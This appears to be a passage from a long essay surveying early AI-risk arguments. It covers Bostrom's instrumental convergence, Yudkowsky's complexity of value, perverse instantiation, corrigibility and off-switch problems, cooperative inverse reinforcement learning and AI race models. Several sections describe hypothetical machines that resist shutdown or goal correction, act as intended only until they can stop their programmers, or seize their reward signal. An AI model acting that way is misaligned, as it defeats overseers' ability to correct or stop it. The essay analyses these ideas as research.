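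Bostrom turned the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because these would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people file a tax return without feeling any drive to do so, because not filing would get in the way of other things they want. He also allowed exceptions, such as an agent that might change its own goals so that others would trust it to keep a bargain.

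A goal of limited scope might be safer. Gallow imagines a machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or inventing new technology would only delay the milk. But Bostrom considers a machine that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to keep checking the count indefinitely, because each check makes success slightly more certain. The two examples are compatible, since Bostrom's works only if the machine loses nothing it values by checking again, whereas Gallow's machine would lose time. Builders can therefore reduce the danger by giving the machine something to lose from extra effort. But as Russell says of a robot sent for coffee, "it is hard to fetch the coffee if you are dead", so the milk robot would still have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off on the way to the shop.

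Some machines don't have this problem because they have no goals. *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, 2016) gives the example of the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that carries out a procedure its designers expect to work. If a kitten has made a mess on the carpet, the Roomba will spread it all over the living room, but it won't resist being stopped.

Gallow and Thorstad both dispute Bostrom's inference that if something is useful to an agent, the agent is likely to pursue it. A billion dollars would help Gallow with most of his aims, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because he would have to sacrifice more than the attempt is worth to him. Thorstad could use more money too, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He adds that the argument for catastrophe requires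 machines that would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which is a much stronger claim than that they would want power.

This is a real gap in Bostrom's reasoning. However, Thorstad stays out of the bank because of the other things he values, and a machine with an omitted variable lacks that kind of restraint. The budget program gives no weight to water, so a thirsty town would not count against any plan. So the dispute depends on how much of what people value would be missing from a machine's goals. Thorstad thinks nobody has shown that the omission would be large enough to cause a catastrophe, and the orthogonality thesis can't show it, because it isn't about likelihood.

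Gallow also tested the thesis more formally. He imagined a perfectly rational machine with randomly chosen desires and asked which choices it would be more likely to make. He found that it would tend to leave less to chance, give itself more choices later and keep its present desires. He found no general tendency to seek survival or resources. The bias toward having more choices later can even endanger the machine. If surviving a round of Russian roulette brings another choice, and the safe option ends the game, the machine will tend to play. One reader objected that Gallow's models contain no actions like acquiring technology, which would give a machine more control over all later events. Gallow answered that his results apply to every decision, but admitted that he did not know which bias would be stronger in the reader's example.

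The item that survived, a machine's tendency to keep its present desires, matters most for the argument about omitted variables. A machine with that tendency will tend to resist people who want to correct its desires, and Gallow accepts that it may not let them shut it down to do so. He does not think it follows that the machine would probably exterminate anyone. Tarsney (2025) partly defends the convergence thesis in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. Tarsney proves that power is useful for most goals in a precise sense, but also that one often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing what it wants. In those situations the thesis predicts very little. It predicts more for an agent with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, which is the case Bostrom cared about most.

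All of this assumes a machine that treats its stated objective as final. Russell and his colleagues at Berkeley studied one that is unsure what people want and tries to give it to them. As Conn describes their result, a robot with a fixed objective disables its off switch, but an uncertain robot leaves the switch alone, because a person who reaches for it is probably about to prevent a mistake. This is a serious reply to Omohundro, because the robot's own goal gives it a reason to accept correction. Russell says the result rests on "reasonable (if not strictly true) assumptions". The robot's incentive to leave the switch alone weakens as it becomes more confident that it knows what people want. The incentive also helps only if people can tell when something is going wrong, and planners who have not yet noticed the water pressure would not reach for the switch.

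## Why could the right goal not simply be written down?

The town planners could have protected the water supply by adding one term to a formula. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom argued that nobody could write a formula that covers everything people care about. Between 2001 and 2016, they and a few other researchers looked for ways to have a machine learn what people want instead, but found that this approach also raised hard problems.

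### Friendly AI

Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's term for AI whose goals are reliably good for people and stay so as it improves itself. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) split the task of building one into problems of content, acquisition and structure. The content problem is getting the machine to make a particular decision correctly, the acquisition problem is enabling it to learn how to make such decisions, and the structural problem is building a machine that wants to learn this. Yudkowsky thought acquisition was probably harder than structure, but only the structural problem was specific to Friendly AI, because anyone building an intelligent machine would have to solve the general problem of learning anyway.

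He had little interest in "endless lists of proscriptions for hapless AIs to follow". Programmers were almost certain to make mistakes, and a machine whose goal was to get things right could help find and fix them. He thought that if the design was good enough, someone with no theory of ethics might succeed just by answering the machine's questions about hypothetical cases.

Yudkowsky was cautious in the way engineers are. A cautious accountant assumes that a toll bridge will get half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. Yudkowsky therefore assumed that an AI would go from modest abilities to superintelligence within weeks or hours, that nobody could restrain it, and that its builders had to avoid every irrecoverable error. He also thought a very fast rise was the most likely outcome. These assumptions account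 for much of the difficulty, because builders with years to notice and correct their mistakes could start with a much cruder goal.

### The mother in the burning building

In 2001, Yudkowsky regarded most stories about devils who exploit the wording of a contract as anthropomorphic. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) tells a similar story of his without a devil, about an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which has no mind and resets time until a specified outcome occurs.

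The pump's owner is in a wheelchair, and his elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. He shows the device her photograph and sets it to favor futures in which she is farther from the building's center. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. The pump has a button for regrets, but the pump strongly favors futures in which nobody presses it. As the owner reaches for the button, a burning beam falls on him.

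Suppose the man who wanted his mother out of the building had ruled out explosions. She might then fall from a second-story window and break her neck, which also gets her out. He could rule out falls too, but each new rule excludes only one way of getting her out. Yudkowsky argues that people reject such plans because they foresee that the mother would die and don't want that, not because they consult a stored rule against blowing up buildings. Someone who writes the rules in advance is trying to record his judgment of every possible future, one at a time.

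Adding "alive" to the wish would help, but the owner also wants her unhurt and not terrified. He would accept the family dog's death to save her but would rather avoid it, and he may not know what he thinks about a convicted murderer's death. Yudkowsky concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

That conclusion holds for a device that searches every physically possible future, but a machine that can do less needs less of human morality. A fire crew can act safely on a four-word instruction, partly because its members share the caller's values and partly because they have only ladders and hoses. Yudkowsky allowed for such limits by setting aside genies that are neither very powerful nor very intelligent.

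In a note added to the story in May 2024, Yudkowsky explained that his argument was about how much information someone would have to put into a superintelligence's goals. He never doubted that a superintelligence could predict what people want. He was responding to some readers who had taken the story as a prediction that machines would fail to understand human values, and he also noted that the pump isn't an AI.

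### When one value is missing

Yudkowsky later called this idea complexity of value. In *Complexity of value*, he defines it as the claim that an AI's goals would have to contain a large amount of data for it to do the right thing without further information from humans. Complexity here means the length of the shortest complete description. The digits of pi are simple in this sense because a short program can generate them, even though they go on forever. A telephone directory is finite, but nobody can shorten it much, and Yudkowsky thinks human values are more like the directory.

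The philosopher William Frankena's textbook *Ethics*, which Yudkowsky cites, lists things that people value for their own sake, including life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. The length of the list doesn't prove that value is complex, since many philosophers have tried to reduce it to happiness or some other single good. *Superintelligence 20*, notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that complexity of value is closely tied to the belief that there are no objective moral truths, which is a minority view among academic philosophers, so people shouldn't be very confident of it. One member of the group replied that simple physics still produces complicated zoology and history, and that morality might be complicated in the same way. Also, what people actually want may be complex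 even if the true morality is simple.

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that there are some human values whose omission from a machine's goals would ruin everything, even if all the others were included. A machine with every human value except the dislike of repetition might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. Another might care about the feeling of making a discovery but not about whether anyone had discovered anything. He claimed that more than one value was essential in this way, but not that all of them were.

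Yudkowsky argued that an efficient machine would try new things for as long as that was useful and then repeat the best option it had found. He was answering the objection that any intelligent machine might have boredom, because boredom is useful. The objection came up again in 2011, when readers on the forum LessWrong discussed his paper *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*. One reader maintained that efficient optimizers do show boredom while much remains unexplored. Another thought this was like saying that they feel hunger whenever they need to eat. The second reader had the stronger argument, because a useful habit of exploring is different from valuing novelty after it has stopped being useful.

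Yudkowsky compared a goal system that is 90 percent right to a phone number with nine of its ten digits correct, which doesn't connect you to someone 90 percent similar to the person you wanted. A commentary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies quotes this comparison in explaining Bostrom's case. The comparison fits a missing value better than a slightly misjudged one. In the town example, leaving water out was ruinous, but halving its weight did little harm. A small error may be ruinous for some human values and do little harm for others, and we can't tell from the comparison which are which.

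In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), the shorter published version of the paper, Yudkowsky held that people can solve the problem of Friendly AI, though not simply. He thought a wise strategy would have the machine learn human values in detail and then refine them by reflection.

### Paperclips and smiles

Bostrom introduced the best-known example of a badly chosen goal in a 2003 essay, "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence". In the example, a superintelligence whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. Bostrom described two ways a superintelligence might fail to benefit humanity in general. Its creators might choose to make it serve only themselves, or, as in the paperclip example, a well-meaning team might make a big mistake in designing its goals.

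The philosopher Steve Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, pointed out that even the goal of making paperclips is hard to specify. The definition has to settle whether staples count, and whether a clip 20 nanometers long counts even though it could never hold a sheet of paper. If an object counts only when it has a fair chance of being useful, the machine has to leave some paper and some people to clip it, which makes it considerably less threatening. The example therefore works only with a crude definition of a paperclip, though that is also the kind programmers would find easiest to write.

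In chapter 8 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used the term "perverse instantiation" for satisfying a stated goal in a way that defeats the intention behind it. If programmers told a superintelligence to make people smile, it could paralyze their facial muscles into permanent grins. If the programmers then forbade it to interfere directly with facial muscles, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they instead asked it to make people happy, it could put electrodes in the pleasure centers of people's brains. According to the IEET commentary, programmers overlook such methods because human habits of thought filter them out, and a machine may lack those filters.

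Programmers could also ask for less. The machine that had to make exactly 32 paperclips never stopped checking its count, so they might let a machine stop once it is 95 percent sure of success. Bostrom answered that nothing guarantees the machine would reach 95 percent by a method people would recognize as sensible. The commentator found such replies hard to assess, since Bostrom could always suggest another outlandish possibility. The complaint is fair, because such examples show that nobody has proved a goal safe without showing how likely the machine is to choose the bad method.

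In response to this uncertainty, the reading group's notes on the chapter, *Superintelligence 12*, propose research on better ways to specify limited goals and on when anyone could be confident that a goal has no perverse instantiation. They also suggest studying whether a badly designed AI would be more likely to take over the world or just not work. A satellite navigation system given the wrong address still guides the driver efficiently to the wrong place, but one with crossed wires usually doesn't work at all.

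One member of the group proposed telling the machine to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing anyone or preventing the world from going on as usual. The member thought this was an easy solution, because a machine that could understand "paperclip" should also understand "as usual". This seems right about understanding English, but "as usual" is much harder than "paperclip" to write in code, because every action changes something and people object to only some of the changes.

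### From words to code

Bostrom used the term "value-loading problem" for the problem of getting an artificial agent to pursue human values as its own goals. He began chapter 12 with the most direct method, a table that lists every possible state of the world and gives each a score. This would work for tic-tac-toe, which has 5,478 legal positions. But a panel of only 300 lamps, each on or off, has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

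The programmers therefore need a rule that can score states nobody has listed. If the rule mentions happiness, they have to define happiness, ultimately in terms of mathematical operations and the contents of the computer's memory. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition even in ordinary words. Vision feels effortless because people don't notice the enormous amount of processing their brains do, and Bostrom suspected that human values seem simple for the same reason.

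*Superintelligence 20* quotes at length from a review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objected that vision is itself a problem in AI, one Bostrom assumes somebody will solve. Nobody needs to write down a definition of a cat if a machine can learn to recognize one. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, used the same comparison more hopefully in a talk at Google, *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. He thought that specifying human values by hand was even more hopeless than specifying a cat by hand, but that a system might plausibly learn the concept of value.

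Bostrom reviewed eight methods, most of which involve some kind of learning or selection.

| Method | How it would work | Bostrom's main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit representation | Programmers write the values in code. | It might suit modest, limited goals, but human values are too complex. |
| Evolutionary selection | Programmers generate many candidate machines and keep those that pass a test. | A machine may pass without having the intended values, and the rejected ones might be able to suffer. |
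| Reinforcement learning | The machine receives a reward signal for good behavior. | Its goal is the signal itself, which a clever machine could seize. |
| Associative value accretion | The machine picks up values from experience, as people do. | The human mechanism may be hard to copy, and a poor copy could pick up different values. |
| Motivational scaffolding | The machine starts with a simple goal, which programmers replace once it has richer concepts. | It may resist the replacement, and programmers must be able to read its concepts. |
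| Value learning | The machine has a fixed aim of satisfying values that it must discover. | Nobody knows how to define formally what it should discover. |
| Emulation modulation | Researchers copy a human brain into a computer and adjust its motives, for example with the digital equivalent of drugs. | The adjustments may be too imprecise, and such experiments raise ethical problems. |
| Institution design | Builders combine many agents in an organization whose members check one another. | It is unclear how well the checks would hold. |

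Petersen illustrates the doubt about reinforcement learning with a machine whose programmers reward it whenever its camera shows a big pile of paperclips. The machine learns to stare at a photograph of one. Petersen suggests using several reward signals, since they would be harder to fake together. Evolution did something like this by making eating and mating separately rewarding. But he concedes that many signals are less likely to help if the machine can redesign itself, because it could trigger its reward circuit directly. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments with electrodes in the brain.

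Several of the other methods have a timing problem. A simple machine can't represent anything as complicated as human values, so the programmers have to wait before giving it those values. If they wait until it is superintelligent, it may resist any change to the goal it already has, for the reasons Omohundro gave. One option in the reading group's notes is to leave the machine switched off until it is clever enough, but it probably has to run to learn about the world. The programmers therefore need a period when it understands enough to receive human values but is still too weak to refuse them, and they may not know whether that period will last years or minutes.

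Of the eight methods, Bostrom considered motivational scaffolding and value learning promising and wanted more research on both. Davis quotes him calling value loading "a research challenge worthy of some of the next generation's best mathematical talent".

### Wouldn't it know what we meant?

Davis thought that understanding ethics as people do today was one of the easier problems in AI. A machine skilled at manipulating people would need a good grasp of what they consider moral, and he couldn't see why it would then be hard to get it to follow that morality. He proposed naming some admirable people, now dead, whose biographies the machine has read, and telling it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. The people must be dead so that the machine can't change their minds.

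The AI researcher Richard Loosemore had made the related objection that a machine confusing human pleasure with a permanent drip of dopamine would be confused about much else too, and would never become powerful enough to be dangerous.

Bostrom's reply, as quoted in the IEET commentary, concedes that "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant." But, as with the budget program and the town's need for water, knowing this would not change its goal. It might, for example, act as the programmers intended until it was strong enough to stop them from switching it off. Similarly, a tax lawyer looking for a loophole usually knows what the legislature intended and uses that knowledge in the search.

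Making "do what we mean" the machine's goal would not remove the difficulty, because programmers would have to specify that goal at the start, before the machine understood much of anything. They could not ask the finished superintelligence how to write the program it would grow out of. By the time it understood the instruction, it would already be pursuing whatever they had actually written. Davis's plan has the same difficulty. One reader worried that the machine could satisfy it by rewriting the biographies. Another thought programmers could avoid this by making the goal refer to the people rather than the books. That may well be possible, but they would still have to find out how.

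This reply answers Loosemore, because it shows that understanding alone doesn't make a machine safe. It answers Davis less conclusively, because he asked what would stop programmers from connecting the machine's understanding to its goals. The main obstacle is timing. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence*, a later forum post, makes explicit the assumption that people had to set a machine's goals before it began to learn. Early writers thought so because they expected a system that might improve very quickly and unpredictably. If a machine instead comes to understand people while they can still correct it, programmers could use its understanding to specify the goal.

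Petersen is hopeful for a different reason. He agrees with Bostrom that a superintelligence would have to learn its final goals, but he thinks learning a goal is a kind of reasoning about it. When Scrooge gives up money for good company in Dickens's story, he seems to have acquired a better goal, not just a different one. Petersen thinks people do this by making vague aims more precise until they fit together with one another and with their beliefs. A superintelligence might do the same and become ethical in the process. He admits that this is probably not enough, since a perfectly consistent tyrant could aim at as much suffering as possible. He therefore also relies on beliefs that he expects any superintelligence to hold about what makes it a single agent over time, which makes his argument depend heavily on a disputed theory of agency.

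### What people would want if they knew more

A machine that could learn people's values would still need to know which values to learn. People often want things because of mistaken beliefs. Suppose a man asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would fulfill his request without getting him the diamond he wants.

Yudkowsky extended this idea to humanity in 2004, in a proposal called coherent extrapolated volition. The machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. It would then act on those wishes where they agree. He considered debates about the right values a distraction until someone had solved the technical problem, because until then a designer's intentions would not affect the outcome.

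Bostrom discussed the proposal at length in *Superintelligence* as an example of "indirect normativity", in which programmers specify a process for finding the goal and leave the machine to carry out that process. He liked that this leaves room for moral progress. If the ancient Athenians had built a machine to enforce their values permanently, it would still be protecting slavery. He also thought people would have less reason to fight over control of the machine if it took everyone's wishes into account.

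Under this proposal, someone still has to choose whose wishes count, and perhaps whether to include animals and future people. The idealized wishes of eight billion people might have very little in common. Programmers would also have to define "knew more" and "the people they wish to be" in code, which looks about as hard as defining happiness. Bostrom accepted that this was far beyond anyone's ability.

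Davis thought that asking a machine to look for a better morality was dangerous as well as unnecessary. The machine might conclude, like the king of Brobdingnag in *Gulliver's Travels*, that humans are odious vermin, and decide to replace them. He would feel safer with a machine guided by the morality of 2014, or even of 1700. This objection is strongest against a machine told to find the moral truth and act on it. Coherent extrapolated volition starts from what humans would want, and better-informed humans seem unlikely to want their own extermination. But Davis could reply that nobody could check the machine's work.

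### Learning from examples

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested in 2001 that machines could learn to recognize human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then value it. Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligence might fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Magical Categories* quotes Hibbard's reply that a machine better than people at reading expressions would not be fooled by a picture of a smile.

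But a machine could pursue the wrong goal without being fooled. In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), a collection of short essays, Yudkowsky described programmers who show a machine examples of smiling, happy people and label them as valuable. While the machine is weak, it makes real people smile, and the method seems to work. Later it becomes capable of building molecular smiley faces. It can tell these apart from people, but the examples didn't determine which of the two it should value. Hibbard took the technical problem seriously and worked on it. By 2012, he explained in the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, he was more worried about machines that would learn the values of their rich and powerful owners perfectly well and dominate everyone else on their behalf.

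Soares addressed such ambiguities in "The Value Learning Problem" (2015), which discusses how a machine could learn what to value from labeled examples. He wanted a system that could notice when its examples fit more than one goal and then ask about a case that would separate them. In Yudkowsky's story, it would ask about a smiling statue before building any. Soares also asked what should happen to a goal when the machine's picture of the world changes. If programmers define diamonds in terms of atoms, and the machine discovers that atoms have parts, it has to work out what now counts as a diamond. And he asked how a machine could infer what its operators intend when their instructions and behavior are imperfect guides. Mathematicians could start on all of these questions without a superintelligence to study.

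His talk at Google gives an example of such work. In the film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broom's score is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. Mickey's own scale would also include something like −10 for a flooded workshop and −1,000,000 for a death, along with much else. He could try to make up for what the broom's score leaves out by adding a button that suspends the broom, and a second objective that rewards it for being suspended when someone presses the button.

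If the broom expects a score of 0.9 from filling the cauldron and only 0.5 from being suspended, it will try to keep people from pressing the button. Mickey can remove that incentive by adding 0.4 to the score for suspension, which makes the two outcomes equally good. But then the broom also loses nothing if the button stops working. It would accept a software update that deleted the button, or build a second broom that ignored it. Soares said that nobody had yet found a way to let people switch the broom between the two objectives while giving it a reason to keep the switch working and no reason to influence whether they use it.

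Because of problems like this, he did not think anyone should focus on the risk of the wrong group building advanced AI until there was reason to believe that the right group could get a good result. Without a solution, he said, developers with good or bad intentions would "end up producing equally bad outcomes". Like the careful-builder test, this claim assumes that both groups switch the machine on.

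### A machine that is unsure of its objective

In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and their Berkeley colleagues Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel published a method called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds behavior that earns a given reward, while inverse reinforcement learning observes someone's behavior and infers what reward would explain it. A machine that adopted the inferred reward as its own could end up with the wrong goal. A robot that watches a woman make coffee every morning should learn to make her coffee, not to want coffee itself.

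The Berkeley researchers described the situation as a game in which the human and the robot share a payoff that depends on a quantity, θ, representing what the human wants. She knows θ, but the robot has only a probability for each possible value and updates these probabilities as it watches her. The robot's objective is therefore to get her what she wants, although it is initially uncertain what that is.

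A robot might find a stack of papers on its owner's desk and estimate an 80 percent chance that they are trash. Throwing out trash gains the owner 1 point, throwing out papers she needs loses her 20, and leaving the stack alone is worth 0. Interrupting her to ask subtracts 0.1.

- Throwing the papers out has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 20 = −3.2.
- Asking, and throwing them out only if she agrees, has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.7.

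So the robot asks. A robot with the fixed objective of clearing the desk would have thrown the papers out.

The owner can help too. If she knows the robot is watching, she might slowly file one sheet in plain view, though this would be a poor way to tidy a desk if she were working alone. The researchers proved that the best way to do a task alone is not always the best way to teach it, so a person who behaves normally may give the robot less information than she could.

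This improves on writing the goal down, because the robot allows that its first guess may be wrong. As with the off switch, the more confident the robot is, the less cautious it becomes. If it is 99.9 percent sure that the papers are trash, throwing them out scores about 0.98 and asking scores about 0.90, so it no longer asks. That is sensible if its confidence is justified. But if its designers never included the possibility that a messy stack might matter to someone, the robot gives that possibility zero probability and never asks about it. The town planners could make the same mistake by building a machine that is unsure how much people value roads and schools but considers no objective that includes water.

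The method also needs an accurate account of how people's behavior relates to what they want. A man who keeps losing at chess doesn't want to lose, and a smoker may want to quit. A robot that assumes people want whatever their behavior leads to would be wrong about both.

Russell regards such questions as part of AI itself. The reading group's notes mention his comparison with nuclear fusion, where containing the reaction is part of the research. However, a machine with a slightly wrong objective may work well enough to be sold, while a fusion reactor that can't contain its fuel produces no power.

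## Did the early writers leave out companies, governments and races?

Some early writers on AI risk did blame the people behind the machines. Wiener certainly did, and by 2012 Hibbard was worried mainly about rich and powerful owners. People close to the Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute also wrote about competition between developers, some of them years before the public had heard of an AI race. A reader could easily miss this, because we learn little from the tales about brooms and paperclips about whoever decides to sell a machine with a slightly wrong objective, or to switch it on before anyone knows what its objective leaves out, except that they mean well.

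By 2009, several authors had called for regulation to slow AI down and allow more time to make intelligent machines safe. Enthusiasts for the technology replied that regulation would fail because countries compete, and some pointed to the failures of efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009), Carl Shulman asked how far the comparison with nuclear weapons holds.

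He gave a fuller answer two years later, when he was at the Singularity Institute. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) argued that an intelligence explosion could turn a lead of a few months into many generations of technology, which might let the leading country safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival. A lead of a few months is plausible, since the first five nuclear powers first tested bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and the Soviet Union took four years to catch up even with spies inside the American project. A government that distrusts its rivals would therefore have a strong reason to hurry.

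Hurrying would be dangerous because an accident would threaten everyone, while the winner would get most of the benefit. For example, a government could speed up its research by giving its AI systems more computing power, but the systems would then work too fast for people to supervise in detail. Shulman and Armstrong also expected the countries that were most optimistic about the risk, or most cavalier about it, to take the lead. This could happen even if every government were honest and careful. If ten governments estimate the same risk and all make some errors, the one that underestimates it most has the least reason to wait.

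Shulman and Armstrong thought that countries had more to gain from a treaty controlling AI than from one controlling nuclear weapons, because merely developing AI would put all of them in danger. Like Joy, they expected compliance to be hard to check, and added that a country that cheated successfully might become too powerful to punish.

### Racing to the precipice

The best-known early work on the subject is a mathematical model, which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, published through the Future of Humanity Institute. It works as follows:

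- There are n teams, and each has a random capability c between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

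The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. At µ = 1, the largest possible difference in skill matters as much as dropping every precaution.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team could do better by changing only its own. Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth se to the team on average, so it gains εse/µ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now slightly more likely to cause a disaster, so it loses ε/n on average. The gain and the loss are equal when s = µ/(en). If µ is at least as large as en, no team gains by lowering its safety level, so every team chooses total safety.

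For two bitter rivals (e = 1) with µ = 1, this gives a safety level of ½ and a 50 percent chance of disaster. With five such teams, the chance is 80 percent. With two teams and an enmity of only 0.5, the chance is zero.

Nobody in the model wants a disaster. If the two bitter rivals both took full precautions, each would still win half the time, and the winner's AI would always work. This would double each team's prospects compared with the race, but neither can achieve it unless the other is careful too.

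The result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues was about information. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble. When every team knows where the others stand, the leader has to worry about a close rival, and it chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between them. A leader who is 0.3 ahead of a bitter rival, with an enmity of 1, therefore runs a 70 percent risk of disaster. The risk is lowest when teams know neither their own strength nor their rivals', because no team can tell whether it needs to gamble.

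More teams usually mean more danger, but adding teams can reduce it when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With µ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 3 percent for two teams and about 1 percent for five. The risk falls because only weak teams take big risks, and the best of five teams is seldom weak.

Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust between nations and groups, sharing discoveries, merging teams and steering research toward approaches that reward risk-taking less. They also thought versions of the model might help regulate AI. So this literature did discuss racing, and it considered that governments might do something about it.

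The model leaves out a lot, as they acknowledged. In the model, all the teams are equally hostile and know exactly how much danger each cut in safety brings. Real developers disagree about the danger, which is why Shulman and Armstrong had expected the most optimistic ones to lead.

### Nine pages in Superintelligence

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought these ideas to a much larger audience. *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading group's notes on part of chapter 14, summarizes his argument. If several projects are close to building AI and the first to succeed will gain a great deal, all of them may sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning. Collaboration would make the projects safer and slower, reduce the damage from conflict and spread the benefits more fairly. Bostrom wanted collaboration to start early, while nobody knew who would gain most from refusing. As a first step he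 proposed a "common good principle", that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals.

The notes include a reply by Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, who thought an AI arms race was already under way. He pointed out that competition between firms can cause races, as can governments' worries about national security. He also doubted that safety and speed always conflict. Customers might prefer ethical companies, for example, and a machine that works closely with people may have to be safe to be useful. One member of the group answered that people should concentrate on the cases where the incentives are bad, since the others need less help. That is sensible advice about where to direct effort, but it leaves open Brundage's question of how common the bad cases are.

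Bostrom discusses races and collaboration for about nine pages in chapter 14, and technology races and international projects in chapter 5. But he has three chapters, about sixty pages in total, on how to control a superintelligence, how to give it values and how to choose those values. Page counts are a crude measure of importance, though these fit what people in the field later said about its priorities.

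### The bad guy bias

Some of the early writers thought that people already paid too much attention to villains. In December 2008 the economist Robin Hanson wrote a blog post called "The Bad Guy Bias", which Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) reprint in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Most of it is a quotation from the journalist Shankar Vedantam, who reported that nations devote far more attention and money to tragedies with a human culprit than to those that cause the most suffering. People hear a lot about murder victims, for example, and very little about victims of car accidents and smoking. Hanson added one sentence, predicting that the same bias would make people worry too much about "evil alien intent" and too little about unintentional catastrophe.

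Hanson was the skeptic in that debate, who doubted that a small team or one machine could suddenly take over the world, so his post is weak evidence of what the believers thought. Yudkowsky's comment under the post is better evidence, and shows that he had considered bad actors and decided they were a distraction. He complained that people kept asking him about ill-intentioned projects, such as terrorists building an AI, instead of trying to understand how "well-intentioned AI projects go wrong by default".

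Yudkowsky had thought about competition too. A few weeks earlier, Hanson had listed the factors that determine how far the best of several competing firms will pull ahead of the others. The final list included antitrust law, leaks of information and firms owning shares in one another. Yudkowsky agreed with the list and suggested some additions, including binding agreements to share the proceeds of risky projects. But he said other people focused on such agreements and on attempts to break up powerful competitors. He focused mostly on how competitors' designs differ and how quickly a machine's improvements would help it improve further.

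The bias that Hanson described is a reason to worry less about malicious actors such as terrorists, but a poor reason to worry less about races. Racing teams can cause a disaster without malice or intent, so someone who corrected for the bias might start to pay attention to the deadlines those teams face.

Paying extra attention to culprits may also be less irrational than it looks. When MinibearRex (2012) reposted the essay on LessWrong as *[SEQ RERUN] The Bad Guy Bias*, one reader pointed out that a threat of revenge can deter a person but not an earthquake. Another answered that people also adapt. If the police make weapons harder to get, criminals look for other suppliers, so the same effort might save more lives if it went toward a danger that doesn't adapt. Both points apply to AI, since a company, unlike an unsolved mathematical problem, can respond to the threat of penalties but can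 also look for ways around the rules.

Two remarks from the field's main funder support the view that the field gave less attention to people's conduct. In a 2015 report, Open Philanthropy wrote that the use of AI for weapons, surveillance and social control had "not been a major focus" for MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, though it might matter as much as losing control of a machine. Its adviser Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, suggested that AI's effect on military strategy and nuclear deterrence might be among the most serious and least studied risks. These remarks are mainly about misuse and military rivalry, so they are weak evidence on whether the two institutes neglected competition between companies.

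Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants in this area, gave the 2017 talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* to effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. He distinguished misalignment risks, where a machine doesn't reliably do what its operators want, from strategic risks, which depend on how powerful actors respond to the prospect of advanced AI. His examples of strategic risks included races between governments or between companies. He said such risks had "historically been less emphasized" in the movement.

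Dewey also admitted that his organization wasn't really sure how to build a field of AI strategy. Computer science departments already employed people who could work on misalignment, but no discipline trained people in geopolitics, the history of technology and machine learning together. Some of the difference in emphasis may have come from not knowing whom to fund.

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of the field, mentions that machines might outcompete people for jobs, but it too concentrates on the possibility that machines will act "in ways not intended by their creators".

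### Is a race the cause, or does it make things worse?

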